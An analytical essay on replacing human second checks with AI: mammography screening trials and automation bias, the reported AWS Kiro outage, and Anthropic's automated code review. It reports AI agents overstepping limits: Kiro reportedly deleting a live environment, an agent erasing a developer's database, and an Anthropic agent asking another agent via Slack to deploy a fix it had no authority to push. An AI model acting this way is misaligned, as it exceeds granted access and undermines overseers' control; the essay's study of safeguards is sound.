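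The second reader is a useful barrier, but not independent of the first. By the end of the two-year follow-up, doctors knew of 866 cancers in these women. The first reader had missed 250 of them, and the second caught 82 of those. If the second reader had been equally good and the two readers' misses had been independent, the second would have caught about 178. Some cancers barely show on the image, and others grow only after it is taken, so two readers of the same image tend to miss the same ones. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds. Even in hindsight, radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37.

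Readers can also influence each other. The Scottish system lets the second reader look up the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations and found that second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. The pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but the study included only 11 readers and could have missed an effect.

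### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of them, chosen at random, had the usual two readers and no AI. For the other half, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

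A person still read every scan, but the AI replaced most of the second readings and helped the radiologists who remained.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Sánchez presents them alongside the trial's earlier analyses, which provide the detection rates and the workload.

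| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 1.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Using one reader for every scan would have cut it by about half, so only about one scan in ten could still have had two readers.

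### Why cancers between screening rounds matter

A higher detection rate does not prove that the safeguard still works. With AI, radiologists could find many more small, slow-growing cancers but miss a few dangerous ones, and the detection rate would still rise. A missed cancer is discovered only later, often because the woman notices a lump.

In MASAI, *interval cancers* were cancers that screening had not found and that appeared before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. They are a good measure of whether this safeguard has weakened because they are its failures, and they can be counted without relying on the radiologists or the AI to notice their own mistakes.

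The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met this criterion but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The test was also less strict than it looks, since better reading could not have prevented every interval cancer. If only 31% of them are visible in hindsight, as in the Swiss data, screening would have to miss 58% more visible cancers to raise the total by 18%. The 18% rise is the pessimistic end of the range, and the other results favored AI. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 cm or spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48). These results make it unlikely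 that the change weakened screening.

The benefit to the women is less clear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Doctors might have found some at the next screening, at a later stage, while others might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called *overdiagnosis*, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or drugs. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But many overdiagnosed cancers would also fit that description. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

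### Routine use in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study examined AI in everyday practice at 12 German screening sites. It covered 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one reader used AI and 5.7 when neither did. The recall rate was about the same.

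Every scan in PRAIM had two human readers, so the study shows what AI adds to double reading, although it is sometimes cited alongside MASAI as evidence that AI can replace the second reader. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 57% of scans that the AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. One of the researchers, Katalinic, has since said that the two studies justify giving up human double reading when AI is in use, according to AuntMinnieEurope. However, the 16.7% figure includes only cancers that somebody found, and PRAIM had not yet followed the women for long enough to report interval cancers.

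A fair comparison was also harder than in a randomised trial. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better zoom. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it, and the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000 is much larger than the raw difference of about 0.4. The correction held up when they tested it in several ways, but MASAI did not need one because it was randomised.

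Much of the adjusted increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread out of the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The question of overdiagnosis is therefore at least as open in Germany as in Sweden.

### When the AI is wrong

Laboratory experiments are much less reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in the breast. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

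| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got more than half of these scans wrong. But every scan came with a suggestion, so the experiment compared good advice with bad advice and cannot show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A wrong rating also does not always change the decision to recall a woman.

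A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), compared how ten readers from the British screening programme performed on 60 cases, first without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these when working alone and 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases when they used the AI.

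False marks did less damage. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that a scan with no marks may be the riskiest kind, because readers are good at dismissing false marks but search unmarked scans less carefully. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* similarly took a silent alarm to mean that the GPS was working. Alternatively, the readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and also clear more healthy women. The published summary does not show how much of the change this explains.

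### How both results can be true

MASAI's readers could see the AI's scores and marks, so they were exposed to automation bias too. The trial's results already include any cancers they missed because of it. The experiments measured the effect of wrong AI output, while the trial measured the overall effect of an AI that was sometimes wrong and more often right.

Whether AI helps readers overall depends on how often it misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues found that a miss by the AI lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points. If a correct mark raised it by 10 points (an invented figure), readers would do better with the AI as long as it missed fewer than 24% of cancers (10 / 42). If it missed 10%, their average sensitivity would rise by about 6 points. In the experiment, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) because the researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases, and at that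 rate the average would fall by about 5 points. An experiment needs many errors to study their effects, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often errors occur in a clinic.

The effect also depends on which scans lose their second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening found. The other 13% would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. In the Dutch data, the second reader contributed 12% of the cancers found. If that share also held for low-scoring scans, dropping their second reader would lose about 1.5% of the cancers found, or less than one per 10,000 women. Cancers with low scores may be harder to see, so the loss could be a few times larger. It would still be small compared with the 14 extra cancers per 10,000 women that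 screening found with AI in MASAI.

The same version gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found. Under MASAI's rule, two readers examine those scans, and both know that the software rated the scans as high-risk. Choosing scans for double reading at random would have saved as much work, but without this advantage.

The third difference is what readers see and when. In PRAIM, a radiologist judged the scan before the software gave any warning. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers. This order prevents a false mark from influencing the first reading.

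Readers could be falsely reassured, because they could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they opened the scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. Some of that difference is sensible, since healthy scans are easier to read. Readers still found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal, so they had not stopped looking, but nobody yet knows how many they missed.

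### What the trial cannot show

MASAI tested one version of one AI system in one country's programme. Manufacturers update their software much faster than researchers can collect data on interval cancers. In PRAIM, the manufacturer updated its product ten times in about 20 months and replaced the AI models three times. A later version of MASAI's software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87%, but it did no better on interval cancers. An update could also make the AI worse, and so could new X-ray equipment that produces slightly different images. Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced colleagues might overlook such a decline once they are used to an AI that performs well.

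The trial also cannot show how radiologists perform after ten years of using AI. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that attention can fall within months, though later studies did not find the same decline. MASAI's radiologists knew which group each scan belonged to, and reliance on AI may have made them read the comparison group's scans less well. The trial could therefore overstate the benefit of AI, as could the colonoscopy trials.

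Radiologists might also lose reading skill because they read fewer mammograms. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader examine between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, although the evidence for those limits is weak. A radiologist who now reads 6,000 would read about 3,350 after a 44% cut, unless the programme employed fewer readers.

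Second reading may also help train new readers, a benefit that accuracy trials would not detect. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers start as second readers who can see a more experienced colleague's opinion, so that they learn from it. If AI takes over most second readings, new readers lose most of those opportunities.

### Testing a replacement before adopting it

Uber removed its second operator, and the NTSB described no comparison made beforehand. The Swedish researchers kept the old safeguard for half of the women while they tested the new one, chose a measure that would reveal its failures, and set the largest acceptable increase before they saw the results. Any organisation that wants to replace a human check could copy this approach, though few could run a trial as large. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to record about 175 interval cancers. Where accidents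 are much rarer, a trial would have to count something more common, such as the errors that get past a check.

European advice does not yet reflect these results. In July 2026 the European Commission's guidelines still suggested using AI to support two readers, and advised against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. According to the Commission, the expert group decided on its AI recommendations in July 2023. That was more than two years before MASAI reported its interval cancers. There is now a good case for allowing MASAI's arrangement, in which the riskiest scans keep two readers. The case for using a single reader and AI on every scan is weaker. Eisemann and colleagues cite one study of that option, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. But a higher detection rate gives little information about the cancers that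 both methods missed.

A programme that adopts AI also has to keep checking that the arrangement works. It could send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second reader, but by the rough estimate above, 10,000 such readings would find only about one extra cancer. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans representative of its own patients. That would reveal a faulty update long before the interval cancers did. To find out whether the radiologists' own reading had changed as well, the programme would have to give them some of those scans to read without the AI.

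## The Amazon Web Services outage: a coding agent and two-person approval

The Swedish researchers replaced most second readings on purpose and measured the result. A check can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, if new software has permission to bypass it. That may have happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. An AI system called Kiro reportedly deleted part of a live service, and no second person had to approve the change. The outage was small, and Amazon denies that AI caused it.

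Kiro is a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and changes software by taking actions itself. Amazon launched it in July 2025, uses it internally and sells it to customers.

### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set of components a service runs on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it.

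Amazon employees also described an incident involving another of the company's AI tools, Q Developer. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without stepping in, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its reply on 20 February, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about the problem.

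Amazon traced the error to a misconfigured *role*, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the AI's involvement a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user changes that setting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

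Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

Neither account is ideal evidence. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial interest in defending its own product. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

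### Two-person approval as a barrier

Under two-person approval, one engineer prepares an important change, and the software does not apply it until a colleague has examined and approved it. This is a form of *separation of duties*, the principle that no single person should control every step of a sensitive task. Internet2's *What is Separation of Duty?* gives the example of someone who could carry out a transaction and then delete the record of it. AWS lists both separation of duties and multi-party approvals among the controls on its own operators.

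In a bowtie diagram for a live service, the top event could be the loss of an environment that customers depend on. A mistaken command to delete it would be a threat, and the colleague's approval would be a barrier. This barrier is effective if the software enforces it, and auditable because the system can record who approved what. It is independent only if the colleague forms their own view of the change.

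Two-person approval is probably better at catching drastic mistakes than subtle bugs. The experiments on shared checks suggest that some colleagues will approve without reading closely, but even a hurried reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that a change deletes an entire live environment, just as a pharmacy technician might have stopped at the twentieth tablet.

It can only catch mistakes in changes that go through it, however. Write p for the chance that approval misses a dangerous mistake, and b for the share of such mistakes that bypass approval altogether. The share that reaches the live service is then

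(1 − b) × p + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval misses 5% of dangerous mistakes. If one in ten dangerous mistakes bypasses approval, 14.5% reach the live service, almost three times as many as before. If approval missed 20%, the same bypass would raise the figure only to 28%. A small gap therefore increases the share of missed mistakes proportionally more when the check is good. A manager who audited the approved changes would not find the gap, because the changes that bypassed approval would not be among them.

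### How approval could lapse

Accounts of the Financial Times story differ on whether the approval rule covered Kiro or the engineers. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro itself normally needed sign-off from two people. The Decoder reports that the engineers normally needed a second person's approval, which fits Amazon's statements better. Amazon says Kiro asks its user for permission by default and does not mention a second person, and its later remedy was a rule about access to live systems in general. In both versions, the change went ahead without the usual second approval.

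Inherited permissions alone would not have caused this. If AWS's software had required a colleague's approval for every change made with the engineer's role, Kiro would have needed it too. The role must have allowed the change without approval, which is consistent with Amazon's remark about "broader permissions than expected".

A role like that can exist for a long time without causing trouble. An engineer who knows the rule may ask a colleague for approval even when the software doesn't require it, so the safeguard depends partly on the engineer's habit. An agent given the same task gets the engineer's permissions but not necessarily that habit, and the safeguard can weaken without anyone changing the rule. AWS has not published how long the role had been misconfigured, so this is only a plausible explanation of the December outage.

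The number of people who look at a change depends on both the role and the agent's settings:

| Arrangement | Who works out the change | Who must agree before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, approval enforced | Engineer | A colleague |
| Engineer with direct access | Engineer | Nobody |
| Agent with direct access, asking before it acts | Agent | The engineer |
| Agent with direct access, acting without asking | Agent | Nobody |

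The second and fourth rows differ because an engineer with direct access has at least thought about the command before typing it, while nobody has thought about a command that the agent runs without asking for approval. Counting the agent as an extension of the engineer hides this difference, since one operator then acts alone in both rows. The senior employee's description suggests that the engineers were letting the agent act without asking. Amazon has not said whether the engineer in December approved the deletion or had turned off approval requests.

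### Where the accounts agree

Most of the public argument was about whether to blame the AI or the engineer, but the newspaper's sources and Amazon largely agree about the approval barrier. The sources said that no second person had to approve the change. Amazon said that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and listed mandatory peer review among the safeguards it added afterwards, so peer review was probably not mandatory for this kind of change before the outage.

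Amazon's explanation is mostly about the barrier, a misconfigured role, while the newspaper's is also about the threat, Kiro's choice to delete the environment. Both can be true, since a misconfigured role deletes nothing until someone or something uses it, and a colleague can reject an agent's bad plan before it does harm.

Amazon and the employees differ on how general the weakness was. Amazon describes one role with the wrong settings, which it could correct in minutes. The employees describe a company practice of giving agents their operators' permissions, which would expose every system where an engineer had too much access. Amazon's remedy went further than correcting one role, and the employees reported the same lack of approval in the second incident. Both points favour the employees' account, though a careful company might well tighten its general rules after a single mistake.

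### A person and an agent with the same permission

AWS's own security advice weakens the idea that the AI's involvement was a coincidence. AWS explains that developers often have broad permissions because their employer trusts them to judge what to delete and when. An agent that inherits those permissions "operates without that judgment at machine speed". In one of AWS's hypothetical examples, an agent assigned to clean up temporary files mistakes live data for them. The advice is general and does not mention the December outage.

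The loss of judgement matters most just before a drastic step. A person about to delete a live environment may hesitate, check its name again or ask a colleague. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that people "pause or escalate when something seems unusual", while agents may not recognise an ambiguity that is obvious to a person. That pause is an unofficial safeguard, like the technician's in the hospital pharmacy.

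An agent's speed makes its mistakes harder to interrupt. According to AWS, an agent can send thousands of commands in seconds. If somebody notices a problem after one minute, a person who enters a command every ten seconds will have made six changes, while an agent that sends 100 a second will have made 6,000. An alarm that gives a colleague time to stop a person may therefore come too late to stop an agent. Speed may not have mattered in the December outage, since a person can also delete a great deal with one command.

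Even if Amazon is right that mistakes are no more common with AI tools, the tools could still increase the total number of mistakes. If an agent makes five times as many changes as a person and gets the same share of them wrong, it makes five times as many mistakes. Managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget, so any role with excessive permissions was increasingly likely to be used by an agent.

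Amazon is right, though, that systems can fail badly without an AI agent. In October 2025, a bug in ordinary automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and the payment service Venmo. That was far more serious than the loss of a cost-reporting tool in one region.

A similar case outside Amazon also began with a human error. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for duplicates that it could safely delete and erased a database holding years of course data. AWS support helped him recover it. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and that by letting it both make and execute the changes he had removed the checks that should have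 prevented the deletion. He had no second engineer to ask, so his own review was the safeguard.

### Restoring the check

AWS's main remedy was mandatory peer review for access to *production*, the live systems that customers use, and it also trained staff. Peer review addresses the gap whichever account is right, because it applies to engineers as well as agents. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

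AWS warns that reviewers who get too many requests approve them by reflex, so it advises companies to require human approval only for actions with serious consequences. Alert fatigue had the same effect on the pharmacists in San Francisco, and it also affects how users respond to coding agents' permission prompts.

Another remedy, which AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends, is to give an agent its own, more limited credentials instead of the developer's. AWS can also label requests that an agent sends through certain AWS-run connections, so that a rule can block the agent from deleting files while still allowing the developer to delete them. But many coding agents can also run commands directly, as the developer would, and the rule does not stop those requests because they carry no label. Limits on the role itself are more dependable because they apply to these requests too.

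Kiro's own developers limit their agent in this way. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts it examines, so it cannot delete anything in them even if it misjudges a situation. It diagnosed one incident in under 14 minutes, at half past two on a Sunday morning, and an engineer decided what to do next. The example comes from a company blog promoting the product, but it shows that an agent can save a lot of time without permission to change live systems. Read-only access does not prevent an engineer from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

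### The reported rule on senior approval

In March 2026, a series of outages hit Amazon's shopping site, which is separate from AWS. One kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff about a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document had at first named such changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

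In a second public correction, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error. But it also admitted that a barrier was too weak when it added that its systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have".

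Amazon did reportedly tighten its checks in another way. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, citing internal documents seen by other outlets, describes temporary rules for about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get extra approvals and document their changes more fully. These rules are compatible with Amazon's denial if they covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped. The reported email about senior sign-off contradicts the denial, and the published evidence does not show which is correct.

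Rules based on the importance of a system are also easier to apply than rules based on the use of AI. Engineers know which system they are changing, but may not agree on how much AI help makes a change "AI-assisted". If most engineers use AI tools every week, as Amazon wanted, a rule for AI-assisted changes would soon cover most of what junior and mid-level engineers produce, and senior engineers would have to review all of it.

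## Code review at Anthropic: from human readers to layers of automated checks

Amazon reportedly responded to its outages by having senior engineers check more AI-assisted code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has instead reduced human review on the team behind its coding agent, Claude Code. Software now does most of that team's reviewing, and some changes need no human approval. The team made this change deliberately, whereas the second person's approval at AWS seems to have lapsed by accident. The team has published its process and some of the results.

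### What human review does

A programmer who wants to change a team's shared code submits the change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can check before it becomes part of the product. Traditionally, one colleague reads it line by line, asks for corrections and then approves it.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two co-authors, 2026) describes review as a way both to find and fix problems before they reach users and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. *Socialize the plan* (2026), an essay by a senior engineering leader, describes the shared understanding as a side benefit, with information spreading through the organisation and people talking to each other, learning and teaching.

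In a bowtie diagram for software, finding faults is a prevention barrier. Shared understanding is more like a degradation control, because a reviewer who knows how a system's parts fit together is more likely to see that a harmless-looking change to one part will break another.

### More changes than people can read

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, according to Wang. In Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. Assuming, for illustration, that a person needs ten minutes to read each change, reading them all would have taken about 50 people working full-time in May and more than 600 in September.

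At other companies, review has lapsed under this kind of load. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the vendor Faros in which merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani, who also co-wrote Wang's post, finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Reviewers fell behind, and merging unread code became normal, even on teams with disciplined engineering practices. Faros sells products to companies with this problem, so it has an interest in alarming numbers.

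### The path of a change

Wang's post, published on 15 October 2026, describes what happens to a typical change to Claude Code.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before submission | Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session |
| Required tests | Automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the change |
| AI code review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and open findings block the change |
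| Security review | A separate AI review runs, and its open findings also block the change |
| Human approval | A classifier, software that sorts changes by risk, asks for approval from zero, one or two people |
| Merge queue | The tests run again with the change applied to the latest shared code |
| Release | Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and it then reaches customers in stages |
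| Recovery | The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, then switch off the feature, fix it or undo the change |

Staged release and recovery are mitigation barriers. They work well against a crash or a broken button, because users soon notice and undoing the change solves the problem. They are much less effective against a change that exposes customers' data, because undoing the change doesn't make the leaked data private again.

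The classifier works much like the software in the Swedish mammography trial, which picked out the scans that needed a second radiologist. But in that trial, one radiologist still read every scan. Anthropic's lowest tier requires no human approval, so if the classifier wrongly labels a dangerous change as safe, the automated checks may be the only remaining safeguard.

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated tests among them. These choices are sensible because a faulty updater could keep a repaired version from reaching users, and a bad change to the test files could weaken the check on every later change. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* similarly advises customers to prevent an agent that is fixing a bug from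 editing the test that checks the fix.

### At most one human

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, with no increase in incidents or *reverts* (changes that the team has to undo). To measure progress, it counts human approvals and comments and tracks how long each change waits for a person.

When Claude writes the code, the human author is usually the engineer who asked for it. Under this goal, that engineer may be the only person involved. Other agents check the work, so some separation of duties remains, but a second person is no longer guaranteed to look at it.

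Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked two team members how they had come to trust automated checks. Cat Wu said the team was moving towards a world where "humans don't need to be in the loop", although the owners of the most critical code still reviewed every change to it by hand. People reviewed everything at first, but over more than six months the team dropped human review for files where the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues".

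That is a reasonable way to build trust, but the 100% can only refer to issues that somebody found. A fault that the human and the AI both missed would not have lowered the score unless it later caused trouble. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer. paddo reports that the team rejects any update to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score. This guards against repeats of past faults, but gives less evidence that the reviewer will catch new kinds.

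Automated review has also created problems. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that an automated reviewer focused mostly on code that predated the change.

### Self-approved projects and sampled checks

Anthropic's security team has also handed over some of its own checks. In August 2026, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, described a review that takes place before a team builds something new (*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*). Claude compares the design with a catalogue of known attack methods and suggests protections. Once the security team trusted Claude's assessments, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough.

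Clinton argues that the design review matters less than it used to. It once saved months of rebuilding, but engineers can now build several prototypes in hours. Rebuilding does take less time now, but if the design review catches fewer flaws, the later checks have to catch more of them.

Clinton says that people still strictly control approval for entire codebases. Elsewhere, software may approve a change, but it records its reasons, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. New AI reviewers start in a "shadow mode" in which a person must approve their comments. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past them. This is a *seeded-fault test*, which plants known errors and measures how many a checker catches. It is probably the best available way to find out whether the AI reviewers work, but Clinton gives no results from these tests.

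Sampling works better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose software approves 30,000 changes a day, one in 10,000 contains a serious fault, and people re-read a random 1%. They would come across such a fault about once a month, while roughly 100 others went through. Weighting the sample towards risky changes helps only if the software can identify them.

### An agent that asked another agent

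Clinton also describes an agent that investigates alarms in Anthropic's live systems. It could read logs, write documents, post messages in company channels and sometimes write a fix, but it had no permission to deploy one. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack on its own initiative and asked that agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review stopped the attempt.

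At AWS, Kiro reportedly inherited its operator's permissions. Anthropic's agent had narrow permissions, but it could message an agent with broader ones. Each of its permissions would have looked harmless if checked separately. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits must cover its access to other agents, and that security teams should rely on controls over access and actions rather than on instructions to the model or assumptions about what it can do.

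The human review worked as intended here, which is a reason to keep it for changes that agents start themselves. The problem was that the agent had no authority to deploy the fix. An AI reviewer might also have stopped it, but it would have been judging the code, which may have been perfectly good.

### Was the old review any better?

Anthropic's best argument is that human review was never very thorough. According to Clinton, the share of changes that drew substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in its AI reviewers, which now must prove each finding is valid. He also estimates that the new automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The checks in use at the time missed all of those bugs.

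AI reviewers can also check more of the surrounding code than a busy colleague would. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the launch announcement for the commercial version, describes a case where the reviewer found an older bug in code next to the change, where a person scanning the change would not normally have looked.

The 16% figure doesn't show how many faults reviewers missed, because a change without comments may simply have been a good one. The rise to 54% could partly reflect more faults in the code. The estimate about past incidents would be too generous if Anthropic had used those same incidents to improve the reviewers, as the Claude Code team does with its own incidents.

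The launch announcement put the average price of a review at $15 to $25. Reviewing 30,000 changes a day would therefore cost $450,000 to $750,000, although Anthropic doesn't have to pay its own list price. Clinton expects the cost of each scan to fall and says that every company must decide how much coverage it needs. Cutting the review budget could weaken automated checks in the same way that a staff shortage weakens human review.

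### What the fall in reverts can show

From June to September, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is the main evidence that having fewer human readers did no harm, and it makes a large increase in ordinary, visible faults unlikely. But if changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

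The share can also fall while review gets worse, because it depends on how good the code is to begin with. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a fault and review misses 20% of those, so 2% of all changes go through with a fault. If a better model then writes the code and only 4% of changes contain a fault, the share falls to 1.2% even if review now misses 30% of the faulty changes. These numbers are invented, but in July, in the middle of the period, Wu did describe Anthropic's new Fable model as a step change.

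The mix of changes may have shifted as well. Wu said that Claude Tag, an agent that works in the company's Slack channels, now lands 65% of the product engineering team's changes. Among other uses, it watches for bug reports and proposes fixes without being asked each time. If a team doubled its output by adding small fixes that it almost never had to undo, the share of changes it reverted would fall by nearly half, even if review had not improved.

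Teams can also leave a faulty change in place and add a correction instead of reverting it. Coding agents make corrections easy to write, so some faults that would once have led to a revert may now lead to another pull request.

The most serious faults barely affect the revert rate. If the team reverts 1,000 of every 100,000 changes, a rise from one disastrous change to three would be too small to notice. A concealed fault would not affect the rate at all, because nobody reverts a change they believe is fine. Clinton's team explicitly plans for an attacker taking over an agent and using it to insert malicious code. In an AI company, code review is also an *oversight layer*, a check that could catch a misbehaving model, and the revert rate gives almost no information about how well it does that.

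Anthropic makes enough code changes to test the question directly. It could randomly pick some of the changes that need no human approval, have a person review them, and compare the faults that later surface in those changes with the faults in the rest. Most faults are much more common than interval cancers, so such a trial could produce results far sooner than the Swedish one.

### Reviewers from one model family

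In the Claude Code team's process, Claude writes most of the code and, as paddo points out, every AI reviewer is Claude too. Several copies of Claude may misunderstand something in the same way, and a vote among them would then not catch the mistake.

Clinton disagrees, saying that Anthropic's reviewing agents, which each have their own narrow task, "do not share biases and blindspots". Narrow tasks should help, because an agent that only looks for access-control errors is less likely to miss one while checking for something else. They help less if the underlying model doesn't recognise the error.

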